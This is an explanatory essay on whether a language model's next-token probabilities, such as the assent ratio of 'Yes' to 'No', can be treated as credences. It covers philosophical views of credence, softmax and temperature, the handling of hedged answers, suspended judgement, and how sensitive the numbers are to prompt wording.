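# Reading credence and strength of belief off next-token probabilities in language models

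## Degrees of belief and next-token probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. A chatbot writes its replies by drawing from these probabilities, one piece at a time. Philosophers and statisticians have long used numbers between 0 and 1 to represent how strongly a person believes a claim. Some researchers now ask a model a yes-or-no question and treat the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the strength of its belief that the answer is yes.

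Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" (he did). If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 as the next word, that number could be the strength of a belief about the film. It could equally be an estimate of how often "Yes" follows such a question in the model's training text, or reflect how highly people rated "Yes" answers during training. Someone who just wants to know whether to trust the answer may care only whether answers given a probability of 0.75 are right three times in four.

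Keeling and Street doubt that anyone yet has a sound rule for inferring a belief from a next-token probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), think the assent ratio is such a rule. It is the probability of affirmative answers divided by the combined probability of affirmative and negative answers. Keeling and Street give the same formula but reject it.

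### What a credence is

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. It ranges from 0, when someone is certain a claim is false, to 1, when she is certain it is true. Credences capture differences in confidence that are lost when we describe people only as believing or disbelieving a claim. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson believes both that the sun will rise tomorrow and that she will go to the gym today, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.8 in the second, because her motivation tends to fade during the day.

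A credence is attached to a proposition, which is the content a sentence expresses rather than its wording. "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "The director of Fight Club was Fincher" express the same proposition, so a person has a single credence for both. Other attitudes also have propositions as their objects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and another could fear or doubt the same thing. A number attached to a proposition is therefore a credence only if it represents how strongly someone believes the proposition, rather than how much they want it to be true or how often they mention it.

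Credence is also easy to confuse with a belief about chances. Hofweber and colleagues point out that believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France differs from believing that the chance of Paris being in France is 99%. The second belief would be odd, since the location of Paris isn't a matter of chance. Similarly, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be almost certain that its chance of landing heads is one half. She then has a credence near 1 in that claim about chance, but a credence of 0.5 that the coin will land heads.

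Jackson reports that some philosophers want to reduce credences to beliefs about probability, so that a 0.5 credence in heads is just the belief that heads has a probability of 0.5. The standard worry is that creatures without any concept of probability still seem surer of some things than of others. The dispute bears on language models because a model can put 0.75 on "Yes" without writing a sentence about probability, such as "there is a 75% chance that Fincher directed it." If the 0.75 is a credence at all, it is a credence in the plain claim that Fincher directed the film.

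Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, compares two classic views of what a credence is. On the mentalist view, which philosophers tend to favour, credences are psychologically real states that combine with desires to cause what a person does. For example, she takes an umbrella because she is fairly confident of rain and dislikes getting wet. On the behaviourist view, more common among economists, a credence merely represents a person's preferences, and a theorist can work it out from her choices without making any claim about her psychology.

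Bets give the simplest version of the behaviourist view. If Ann will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry, her credence in rain is 0.8. The statistician Leonard Savage offered a far more general construction. He started from preferences among acts, where an act $f$ assigns an outcome $f(s)$ to each state $s$ the world might be in. The preferences have to obey certain axioms. One is transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C). Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which of the two a person prefers. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if she were maximising expected utility, which for a finite set of states is

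$$EU(f) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here $u$ measures how good each outcome is, and $P$ is her credence function. The preferences determine $P$ uniquely, and $u$ up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it", which sounds like psychology. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

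But choices can be a poor guide to confidence. Jackson retells two well-known cases. A Zen monk who is indifferent among all outcomes may be quite sure which mountain he is looking at and still have no inclination to bet on it. And many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. In addition, Savage's theorem covers only people whose preferences obey the axioms, and real preferences often don't. According to Jackson, epistemologists have become less eager to define credence by betting or by such theorems, although either can still help estimate it.

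Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe confidence to a language model must have the mentalist view in mind, for two reasons. First, researchers cite stated confidence levels, answer frequencies and token probabilities as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would cite consistent patterns of choice. Second, researchers often say they want insight into how the model processes a question, which a construct derived from its choices could not give them. This seems right as a description of most of the literature, and it makes the 0.75 harder to interpret. For a mentalist, the number is at best a symptom of some internal state that helps to produce the answer, and whether models have any such state is a separate question. A behaviourist would want to see the model choose between options before assigning it any credence.

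Ramsey and other early writers took credences to obey the laws of probability by definition. Jackson describes a later trend toward treating them as messy human states that can be vague or inconsistent, with the laws of probability as a standard for *rational* credence. Hofweber and colleagues take the same view of credence in models. On this usage, contradictions among a model's numbers would count against the model's rationality, but would not be enough to show that the numbers are not credences.

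### From text to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an identifying number. The network's first layer turns each number in the input into a vector, a point in a space of many dimensions, and places tokens that appear in similar contexts close together. The vectors then pass through a stack of processing blocks called a transformer. Each block revises every token's vector using other tokens in the text, so the vectors leaving the last block carry a good deal of information about the whole passage. A final layer converts this information into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means that the token is more likely to come next.

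The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens with logits $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the probability of token $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive without changing the tokens' ranking, and the division makes the values sum to 1. Users can often set the temperature, $T$. As $T$ approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit. As $T$ grows without limit, every token approaches the same probability.

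Suppose there are only two tokens, and the logit for "Yes" exceeds the logit for "No" by 1.1. For the same network and question, the probability of "Yes" is 0.75 at temperature $T = 1$, 0.90 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.63 at $T = 2$. Training typically uses $T = 1$, which is a reason to make it the default. From here on, next-token probabilities are at $T = 1$ unless stated otherwise.

Most answers are longer than one token. To write "David Fincher", the model draws "David" from its first distribution, adds it to the text, computes a new distribution and draws "Fincher" from that. The probability of the whole answer is therefore a product. For an input $x$ and an answer made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$,

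$$p(w_1, \dots, w_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If "David" has a probability of 0.8, and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.95 after "David", the full name has a probability of 0.76. The probability shrinks quickly as more words are added. Keeling and Street give the example of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each, which have a joint probability of about 0.000014. Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, to keep such small numbers from rounding to zero, which is why programmers talk of "logprobs". Because each added word lowers the total, a long, careful way of saying yes will have a tiny probability even if the model is almost certain to affirm the claim in some wording.

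All of these numbers depend on the network's weights, the billions of values adjusted during training. Wagner and Abend, two computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describe the usual stages of training in *Express Your Doubts* (2026). In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each token of an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. The result is a pretrained model, whose probabilities are meant to match the way text continues.

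Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same kind of penalty to instructions paired with helpful responses, so the model learns the probabilities of good replies to requests.

After that, most developers add reinforcement learning. In the common form, people rate the model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's weights so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Rewards are given for whole responses, and can depend on whether a response is truthful, polite or concise. A newer form rewards working through a problem step by step, often with tools, and produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A "post-trained" model is any model that has been trained further after pretraining.

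The softmax layer works the same way in pretrained and post-trained models. A next-token probability of 0.75 therefore looks the same from either one, even though the two were trained toward different targets.

### Two gaps between the number and a belief

Hofweber and colleagues defend reading token probabilities as credences, but they acknowledge two obstacles. The probabilities are assigned to tokens rather than to propositions, which are the objects of credences. They also measure how likely a token is to appear next in a text, which is different from how strongly anyone believes a proposition.

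The first gap is between words and the propositions they express. "Yes", "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, but each has its own probability. What "Yes" affirms depends on the question, and the same question can be worded differently, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", which may change the model's probabilities. A researcher therefore has to decide which tokens after which question count as affirming the proposition, and how to combine their probabilities. Philosophers call a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities in this way a bridge principle.

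The second gap is between what people say and what is true. Wagner and Abend cite Paik and colleagues (2021), who found that language models tend to describe bananas as green. This is probably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model that has learned this pattern is accurate about text, but anyone who read its probabilities as beliefs about fruit would be misled.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. If a researcher listed every affirmative expression in English and added up the probabilities correctly, the sum would still be the probability of an affirmation, which may or may not follow the truth. A model that had learned only from true and complete reports of the world would still spread its probability over different wordings of the same fact. People arguing about whether 0.75 is a credence often address one problem and wrongly assume that the other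 is solved too.

### Three ways to measure confidence, and three tests

Keeling and Street distinguish three families of methods, one of which is reading off token probabilities. The first is reported confidence, in which the researcher asks the model, "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and takes the reply, say "75%", at face value. The model produces this figure by sampling tokens, so the same question might yield "80%" on another try.

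In repeated sampling, a researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, the researcher infers that it is about 95% confident in that answer. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the inferred confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

The remaining family, the subject here, uses the output probabilities directly, as with the 0.75 on "Yes". It is closely related to repeated sampling. For one-token answers, if the researcher samples at the same temperature and doesn't cut off the unlikely tokens, the frequencies converge on the output probabilities as the number of trials grows. Sampling therefore helps with commercial models whose probabilities are not public, though the estimates are noisy. With an output probability of 0.75, a hundred trials will usually produce between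 66 and 84 "Yes" answers. Reported confidence is not mathematically tied to the probability of "Yes" in this way. A model can put 0.95 on "Yes" and then report a confidence of 70%, and people disagree about which figure to believe. Wagner and Abend hold that anyone who wants probabilities of events in the world should ask the model to state them. Keeling and Street also mention a fourth, more exploratory approach, in which researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a statement is true.

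Whatever the method, three checks on the resulting numbers come up constantly. Calibration is agreement between the numbers and the facts across many claims: of all the claims that get 0.8, about 80% should be true. Probabilistic coherence is agreement of the numbers with one another under the axioms of probability, so that a credence of 0.75 in a claim goes with 0.25 in its negation. The Brier score measures how far a set of credences lies from the truth. For propositions $p_1, \dots, p_n$, with a truth value $v(p_i)$ of 1 if $p_i$ is true and 0 if it is false, Hofweber and colleagues define it as

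$$BR(cr) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(v(p_i) - cr(p_i)\bigr)^2$$

where $cr(p_i)$ is the credence in $p_i$. Many researchers divide the sum by $n$ to get an average. Lower is better. Since Fincher did direct Fight Club, a credence of 0.75 adds 0.0625 to the sum; had the claim been false, the same credence would have added 0.5625.

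## Turning the answer to a yes-or-no question into a credence

Converting next-token probabilities into a credence requires a question that expresses the proposition, a list of replies that affirm or deny it, and a way to handle all other replies. Hofweber and colleagues call their conversion rule the Minimal Assent Connection. They start with the probability of a single word and revise the formula twice, each time because the previous version makes the credence too low. Keeling and Street consider the same three formulas, which they call the simple, additive and normalised bridge principles, and reject all of them.

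Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and finds these probabilities for its reply. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.52 |
| Other assent, such as "yeah" or "indeed" | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.18 |
| Other dissent, such as "never" | 0.02 |
| "Probably" | 0.10 |
| Refusals | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant tokens | 0.07 |

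### From one word to a ratio

Hofweber and colleagues use the template "Is it the case that p?", where p can be any proposition. In their terms a model minimally assents to p if "yes" has a high enough probability of coming next after that question. Credence comes in degrees, so the obvious starting point is the probability itself:

$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{Is it the case that } p?)$$

This is Keeling and Street's simple bridge principle, and in the example it gives a credence of 0.52. It applies to every proposition that can be put into a question, and it uses only the probabilities the network already computes. It also offers a way to connect tokens to propositions, because the question determines which proposition "Yes" affirms.

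The total leaves out any probability assigned to "yeah" or "indeed", so a model that tends to answer "yeah" would appear to have low credence in every claim.

One remedy would be to force a "yes" or a "no", either by demanding it in the prompt or by restricting the model's output to those two words. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to. A new instruction changes the text that the model is continuing, and a restriction changes the model slightly, so the rule would no longer cover every model as it stands. They leave both alone and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting:

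$$as(p) = \sum_{s \in AS} P(s \mid q_p)$$

Here $q_p$ is the question whether p, worded as in the template, and $AS$ is the set of assent sequences, each of which may be several tokens long, as in "I couldn't agree more." Keeling and Street's additive principle is the same sum, but only over single tokens that mean the same as "Yes". The example now gives 0.52 + 0.06 = 0.58.

That is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that take no side. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's stock refusal to address a topic. Keeling and Street point to stray words like "triangle" and "Basingstoke", which always get some probability, however small. In the example, these replies and "probably" take up 0.22 in total. If they took up 0.22 after every question, the model's credence could never exceed 0.78, even if it never disagreed.

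The repair is to compare assent only with dissent. Let $DS$ be the set of dissent sequences ("no", "never" and so on), and let

$$ds(p) = \sum_{s \in DS} P(s \mid q_p)$$

The credence is then the share of assent among the replies that take a side:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

This is the assent ratio, or normalised bridge principle. In the example it is 0.58/0.78, or 0.74. Counting the extra ways of assenting raised the credence by 0.06, and the division raised it by another 0.16. Most of the controversy is about the division.

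Nobody can write down every assent and dissent sequence, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest a shortcut for practical use. The Yes-No approximation counts only "yes" as assent and only "no" as dissent. Here it gives 0.52/0.70, which is also 0.74. At temperature 1 it depends on nothing but the difference between two logits, $x_{\text{Yes}}$ and $x_{\text{No}}$:

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_{\text{Yes}} - x_{\text{No}})}}$$

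The rest of the vocabulary cancels out, so restricting the output to "Yes" and "No" and rescaling, which Hofweber and colleagues decline to do, would give exactly the same number as their shortcut. Their worry about tampering therefore applies more to adding instructions to the prompt, which can change the logits themselves.

The shortcut may be closer to the full ratio for some models than for others, so its accuracy has to be measured for each model. The two agree in the example because "Yes" makes up about nine tenths of the assent and "No" about nine tenths of the dissent. Suppose instead that the model tends to soften its disagreement, so that "No" has a probability of only 0.05 and phrases like "That's not quite right" have 0.15. The full ratio is still 0.74, but the shortcut now gives 0.52/0.57, or 0.91. The shortcut will make a model look too confident if the model is blunter when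 it agrees than when it disagrees.

Researchers use both versions. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, adds up the probabilities of several variants of "yes" and several of "no" before dividing. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses an ensemble of slightly different copies of a model to judge whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. Each copy counts as judging them equivalent if "yes" has at least half of the combined probability of "yes" and "no" at the first token of the reply. This only requires the approximation to fall on the correct side of one half, whereas telling a credence of 0.74 from one of 0.91 requires a much better approximation.

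### Deciding what counts as yes

The formula doesn't specify which replies belong on the lists. Keeling and Street note that infinitely many sequences affirm any proposition once replies can be more than one token long. The sum still can't exceed 1, as long as no sequence on the list is the beginning of another. The probability of "Yes" as an opening already includes every reply that starts with it, so a researcher who lists both "Yes" and "Yes, he did" counts the longer reply twice.

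Counting by openings can also mislead, because an opening doesn't settle what the reply will be. "Yes" can turn into "Yes and no", and "No" into "No doubt about it." *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, calculates the probability of a refusal with the same kind of sum, over a list of typical refusal phrases. The list includes "No,", which is sensible for requests for help, but after a yes-or-no question it would usually express disagreement.

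The answer favored by a model's first-token probabilities can often differ from the one in its full reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the multiple-choice option with the highest first-token probability against the option the model chose in its written reply. For Llama2-7b-Chat, under one set of instructions for a general-knowledge test, the two differed 51.4% of the time. The model's accuracy was 41.0% going by the written reply and 34.9% going by the first token. This was a small model from 2023 answering questions with four options, so the gap may be different for a current model answering yes-or-no questions. It is easy to compare the two answers on a sample of replies, and the Yes-No approximation isn't worth much where they often disagree.

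A researcher can sample complete replies and sort them instead of relying on their openings. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) describes a procedure that first deletes misleading phrases such as "yes and no" and "there are no". It then looks for explicit verdicts like "is yes", then for stock refusals, and finally for the first "yes" or "no" in the remaining text. Verdicts are checked before refusals because many replies object to the request and then answer it, and checking for refusals first would discard those answers. Sampling adds noise to the estimate. A thousand replies from the model in the example would include about 780 that take a side, enough to estimate the ratio to within about 0.03.

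Hofweber and colleagues consider whether the lists might have to change with the proposition, and say it is unclear what plausible cases there would be. Negative propositions seem to be one. Asked "Is it the case that Fincher didn't direct Titanic?", an English speaker who agrees may well reply "No, he didn't." Hofweber and colleagues allow separate lists for each proposition if necessary, which would handle the full sentence, but a bare "No" would still be ambiguous.

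### The dispute over "probably"

Keeling and Street have a more basic objection to the ratio, and better lists would not answer it. Excluding a reply from the ratio needs a justification, and the best they can find is that "Yes" and "No" express attitudes the model could have toward the proposition, while "triangle" doesn't. But "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express such attitudes. If "Yes" counts as evidence because of its meaning, then these words count too, and the ratio leaves them out for no reason.

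Including hedged answers such as "probably" is awkward, because a hedge has two measures of strength, the probability of the token and the degree of confidence the word conveys. Keeling and Street describe a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, and they see no obvious way to combine the two into one credence.

Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges too, and give a reason. They think a model should write "I am certain that p" only if its credence in p is very high, and they treat a mismatch between the two as a kind of incoherence. To find such mismatches, one needs a credence that doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. If "I am certain" and "I doubt it" were used to calculate the credence, the test would partly compare the hedges with themselves.

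*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) tries to get models to use hedges that fit their confidence, which requires measuring the confidence separately from the meaning of the hedges. It estimates the confidence by comparing each assertion in a reply with further samples from the model, and takes the meaning of the hedges from a survey of how people interpret 35 such expressions.

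Researchers classify hedged replies in whatever way suits the task. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* counts "leaning towards yes" as a yes. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of whether models that process video withhold an answer when they should, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. Hofweber and colleagues would exclude both replies.

In the worked example the choice makes little difference. If "probably" counts as plain assent, the ratio becomes 0.68/0.88, or 0.77 instead of 0.74. As a general rule this would be absurd, since a model that always replied "probably" would get a credence of 1. A better idea is to give each hedge a value $v$ between 0 and 1 for the confidence it conveys. If hedged replies have a total probability $h$, a combined credence would be

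$$cr_v(p) = \frac{as(p) + v\,h}{as(p) + ds(p) + h}$$

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles a table of values for $v$ from studies in which people translated such expressions into numbers. Two of the studies put "likely" at 0.72 and 0.70, and the table puts "unlikely" at 0.198 and "very unlikely" at 0.116. If $v$ for "probably" is about 0.7, like "likely", the combined credence in the example is 0.65/0.88, which is 0.74 again, because the formula is a weighted average of the old ratio and $v$, and the two happen to be close.

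So the two scales can be combined, though Keeling and Street's remark might suggest otherwise. But the result may not be a credence, because people disagree on what hedges mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. If the hedge in the example were "possible", that range would allow a credence anywhere from 0.68 to 0.76.

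Using the model's own understanding of the words may not avoid this problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models translated such expressions into numbers much as people do, except that a model's existing belief about the statement distorted the number. In that case, the researcher would already need to know the model's belief to correct the number used to measure it.

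The formula also gives a plain "Yes" the value 1, although people say yes when they are only fairly sure. If "Yes" conveyed 0.95 and "No" 0.05, the example would come out at 0.72. A model that always replies "probably" would get the same 0.7 as one that says "Yes" seven times in ten and "No" the other three. It isn't obvious that the two are equally confident of anything, since the first is consistently moderately confident while the second gives unqualified answers that contradict each other from one sample to the next. This seems to be the part of Keeling and Street's complaint that still holds.

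Leaving hedges out is harder to justify when they weaken an assertion. Hofweber and colleagues suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half. That works for expressions that strengthen an assertion. "Probably p" can't be split in the same way, because someone who says it has not asserted p, so the whole reply has to be discarded. Sometimes that removes nearly everything the model would say. Suppose it gives "Unlikely" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.04. The assent ratio is 0.60, so by this measure the model leans toward a claim that it would call unlikely nine times in ten. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model's words don't match its credence here, and that they want to be able to detect such mismatches. It seems more natural to conclude that the 0.60 is unreliable because it is based on only a tenth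 of the probability. If "unlikely" is taken to express a credence of 0.198, the combined formula gives 0.24.

The line between plain and hedged replies isn't very sharp either. Keeling and Street list "absolutely" as an equivalent of "Yes", and Hofweber and colleagues' example of an assent sequence, "I couldn't agree more", is emphatic.

As a definition of a model's credence, the ratio seems vulnerable to Keeling and Street's objection, since a definition has to give sensible results even when hedges dominate. It can still serve as an estimate when hedges have little probability. Including hedges, whatever value one gives them, changes the ratio by at most $h/(as(p)+ds(p)+h)$, which is 0.11 in the example and would be about 0.01 if hedges had only 1% of the probability. A researcher could include hedges when estimating the credence and leave them out when checking whether the model hedges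 appropriately. Hofweber and colleagues can't easily accept that, because they want one credence function for each model.

### When the model hardly ever answers

Dividing also hides how much probability the model gives to responses other than assent and dissent. Suppose a model gives assent a probability of 0.019, dissent 0.001, and refusals the remaining 0.98. Its assent ratio is 0.95, the same as that of a model that assents with probability 0.95 and dissents with probability 0.05.

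There is some reason to treat the two alike. A witness who has promised to keep quiet may be certain of what she saw, so her silence is no evidence that she doubts it. If she occasionally answers anyway, those answers are a fair guide to what she thinks. Many chatbot refusals could be like this. A developer might train a model to avoid questions about living politicians, whatever the answer is, and then the 2% of replies that do answer are informative.

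But the 98% could also consist of "I don't know." The model would then resemble a student who leaves the question blank on almost every attempt and guesses on the rest, and it would be strange to say that the student believes the answer with a strength of 0.95. The ratio doesn't distinguish the student from the witness, because in both cases it measures only how the model divides the answers it does give. Treating that as the strength of a belief assumes that the missing answers would have been divided in the same proportion.

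Without that supposition, the probabilities give only a range for the share of assent, and that range can be very wide. If every reply that takes no side stands in for a "yes" or a "no" that the model would have given under pressure, the share of assent would be $as(p)$ if all of them were noes and $1 - ds(p)$ if all were yeses. For the worked example, the range is 0.58 to 0.80, which includes the ratio of 0.74. For the model that refuses 98% of the time, the range is 0.019 to 0.999.

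A ratio based on 2% of the probability is also easily distorted by omissions from the researcher's list of answers. If the list leaves out one way of disagreeing that has a probability of 0.01, the reticent model's reported ratio is 0.95, when the correct one is 0.019/0.030, or 0.63. With the talkative model, the same omission would give a reported ratio of 0.96 when the correct one is 0.95.

Anyone who reports an assent ratio can also calculate the total probability of all the "yes" and "no" tokens, as *ALMANACS* does. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) calculated the equivalent total for tasks such as choosing between "Red" and "Blue". Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained, nearly always put more probability on the relevant words than the pretrained models they came from, and GPT-4o's total rounded to 1.00 in at least some of the tests.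 For a model like that, dividing by this total changes almost nothing on ordinary questions. It matters much more for pretrained models, and for any question that a post-trained model tends to avoid answering. Someone who compares a model's ratios before and after post-training may therefore be dividing by very different totals.

### Is there room for suspending judgement?

People can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement about it. The assent ratio assigns every proposition a number between 0 and 1, and it is not clear which numbers, if any, would count as suspending judgement.

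*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends a view on which belief is credence 1, disbelief is credence 0, and suspension is any precise credence in between. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly 0, so assent and dissent both get some probability and the ratio is always strictly between 0 and 1. If the ratio is a language model's credence, then on this view the model suspends judgement about everything, including whether Paris is in France. Attributing beliefs to models on the basis of their ratios therefore requires a looser account of belief, such as a credence threshold below 1.

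The philosopher Jane Friedman argues against identifying suspension with a range of credences. She considers infinitely many alternatives, with no evidence favouring any one over another. Each has to get the same credence, and any credence above 0 would make the total exceed 1, so each gets 0. But with no evidence either way, suspending judgement about any one of them seems permissible. If so, someone can suspend with a credence of 0, which is disbelief on the opposing view. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* replies that the argument conflates two notions of rationality and two ways of lacking evidence. In *Suspended judgment*, Friedman holds that suspending is, or at least involves, having an attitude toward a question. If she is right, no value of the ratio could represent suspension.

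A ratio near 0.5 could reflect several states besides suspended judgement. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, but she needn't be suspending judgement about the coin's bias. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses people who know that their evidence either strongly supports a claim or strongly opposes it, but don't know which. They seem able to have a middling credence without thinking that the probability is anywhere near 50%. The ratio would be the same in all these cases, and for a model that answers at random because it has never encountered the names in the question.

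The replies that the ratio leaves out seem a better place to look for suspension, although they differ in kind. *Being neutral* distinguishes three ways of being neutral on a question: agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgement. It holds that only agnosticism is a genuine attitude of the same family as belief. "I don't know" could express agnosticism, and "Let me look that up" sounds like inquiry. A stock refusal to discuss the topic needn't be neutral in any of these senses, since one can have a firm opinion and still refuse to discuss it. Tests of models tend to group replies differently. *TRAPSBench* counts both refusals and "I don't know" as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts "I can't say" and also replies that point out a flaw in the question.

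How often a model abstains is an uncertain guide to what it knows. *AbstentionBench* found that reasoning models do badly on unanswerable questions, for which abstaining is the right response. A model can therefore give "yes" and "no" a high total probability without having anything to base its answer on. Abstentions can also mislead. To test how far abstaining depends on the prompt, *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) adds "Unknown" to the permitted answers, then replaces it with "Indeterminate" or turns the options into letters.

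Some researchers look for a third state inside the network instead of using two-way measures. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) invented place names such as Staakess and Marbate, so that no model could have learned whether one place is in the other. They trained probes on the internal activity of 16 models to sort statements into true, false and neither, and found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the other two. Probes with only the true and false classes often confidently assigned statements about invented places to one of them.

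The assent ratio has the same two-way structure, because any share of the answers that isn't assent counts as dissent. Adding a third option to the question may not fix this. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad presented the statements as multiple-choice questions, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use a probe of this kind and treat "neither" as suspended belief. If the probe gives a statement 0.40 for true, 0.10 for false and 0.50 for neither, they would say the model suspends judgement on it, whereas dividing out "neither" would leave 0.80 for true. They want to know whether a belief survives when the model considers it together with other claims it doesn't reject, and they deliberately let the probability of "neither"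 count against survival. They also tried a method that divides it out. Its scores clustered toward the maximum of 1.0, although the two methods tended to rank beliefs similarly. The methods differ in other ways too, and neither uses next-token probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence that the assent ratio may be safer for ranking a model's beliefs by strength than for measuring the strength of any one of them.

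## How wording, answer format, sampling and reasoning change the number

The assent ratio of 0.74 in the worked example holds for one wording of the question, one temperature and a model that answers without reasoning first. The researcher has to choose all three, and changing only the temperature can change the same network's ratio to 0.63 or 0.89. Keeling and Street think this is a serious problem because, if a model has credences, its weights should determine what they are, regardless of the researcher's settings.

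### Equivalent questions, different probabilities

"Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are questions about the same proposition, but nothing in the network's architecture forces it to give "Yes" the same probability after both. Perhaps writers use "Is it true that" more often when they are about to debunk a claim. A model that had learned this pattern would give "Yes" a lower probability after the second question without being any less confident that Fincher directed the film.

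The order of the material in a prompt affected the number more than the choice of words did in a test by Dixon (2026), reported in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. Dixon gave two small OpenAI models evidence about which of three states was the true one, and converted their token probabilities into probabilities for the states. When Dixon paraphrased the prompt, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. When Dixon moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states, without changing either, these figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. There were only 24 scenarios, each run twice, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the difference is clear.

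In a smaller test on 12 scenarios, Dixon measured how far the token probabilities themselves moved. The measure was total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. An irrelevant administrative sentence moved the distribution by an average of 0.047 in one model and 0.072 in the other. Contradictory evidence, which ought to change a credence, moved it by 0.174 and 0.258 respectively. The irrelevant sentence therefore had more than a quarter of the effect of counter-evidence in both models. An error of five to seven percentage points is tolerable for sorting claims into likely and unlikely, but it is too large to distinguish a credence of 0.92 from one of 0.97.

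Reported confidence also varies with the prompt. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities with a standard prompt, and again with a prompt stating that answers would be scored by squared error. The root-mean-square difference between the two sets of answers was 0.12 on average, ranging from 0.07 for one GPT setting to 0.22 for a Llama model. But answers to the standard prompt alone had a standard deviation of about 0.10, and only the Llama model showed a difference between prompts that was clearly larger than the variation within one prompt. If each wording is tried only once, sampling noise can easily be mistaken for an effect of wording. Token probabilities are less prone to this problem. A model that answers immediately gives practically the same probability every time, so any sizeable difference has to come from the prompt.

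On a larger scale, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. One of the ten, called P(True), asks the model whether a given answer is true and takes the normalised probability of "True", which makes it a close relative of the assent ratio. The robustness score for a method is

$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

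where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidence in the answer to question $i$ across equivalent prompts. If no two prompts may differ by more than 0.1, no $s_i$ can exceed 0.05, so the score has to be at least 0.95. Most methods did well on this measure. However, the score counts only those prompts that lead to the same answer. If one wording produces "David Fincher" and another "Sofia Coppola", the second drops out of the calculation, although it is the case that should worry someone measuring credence the most.

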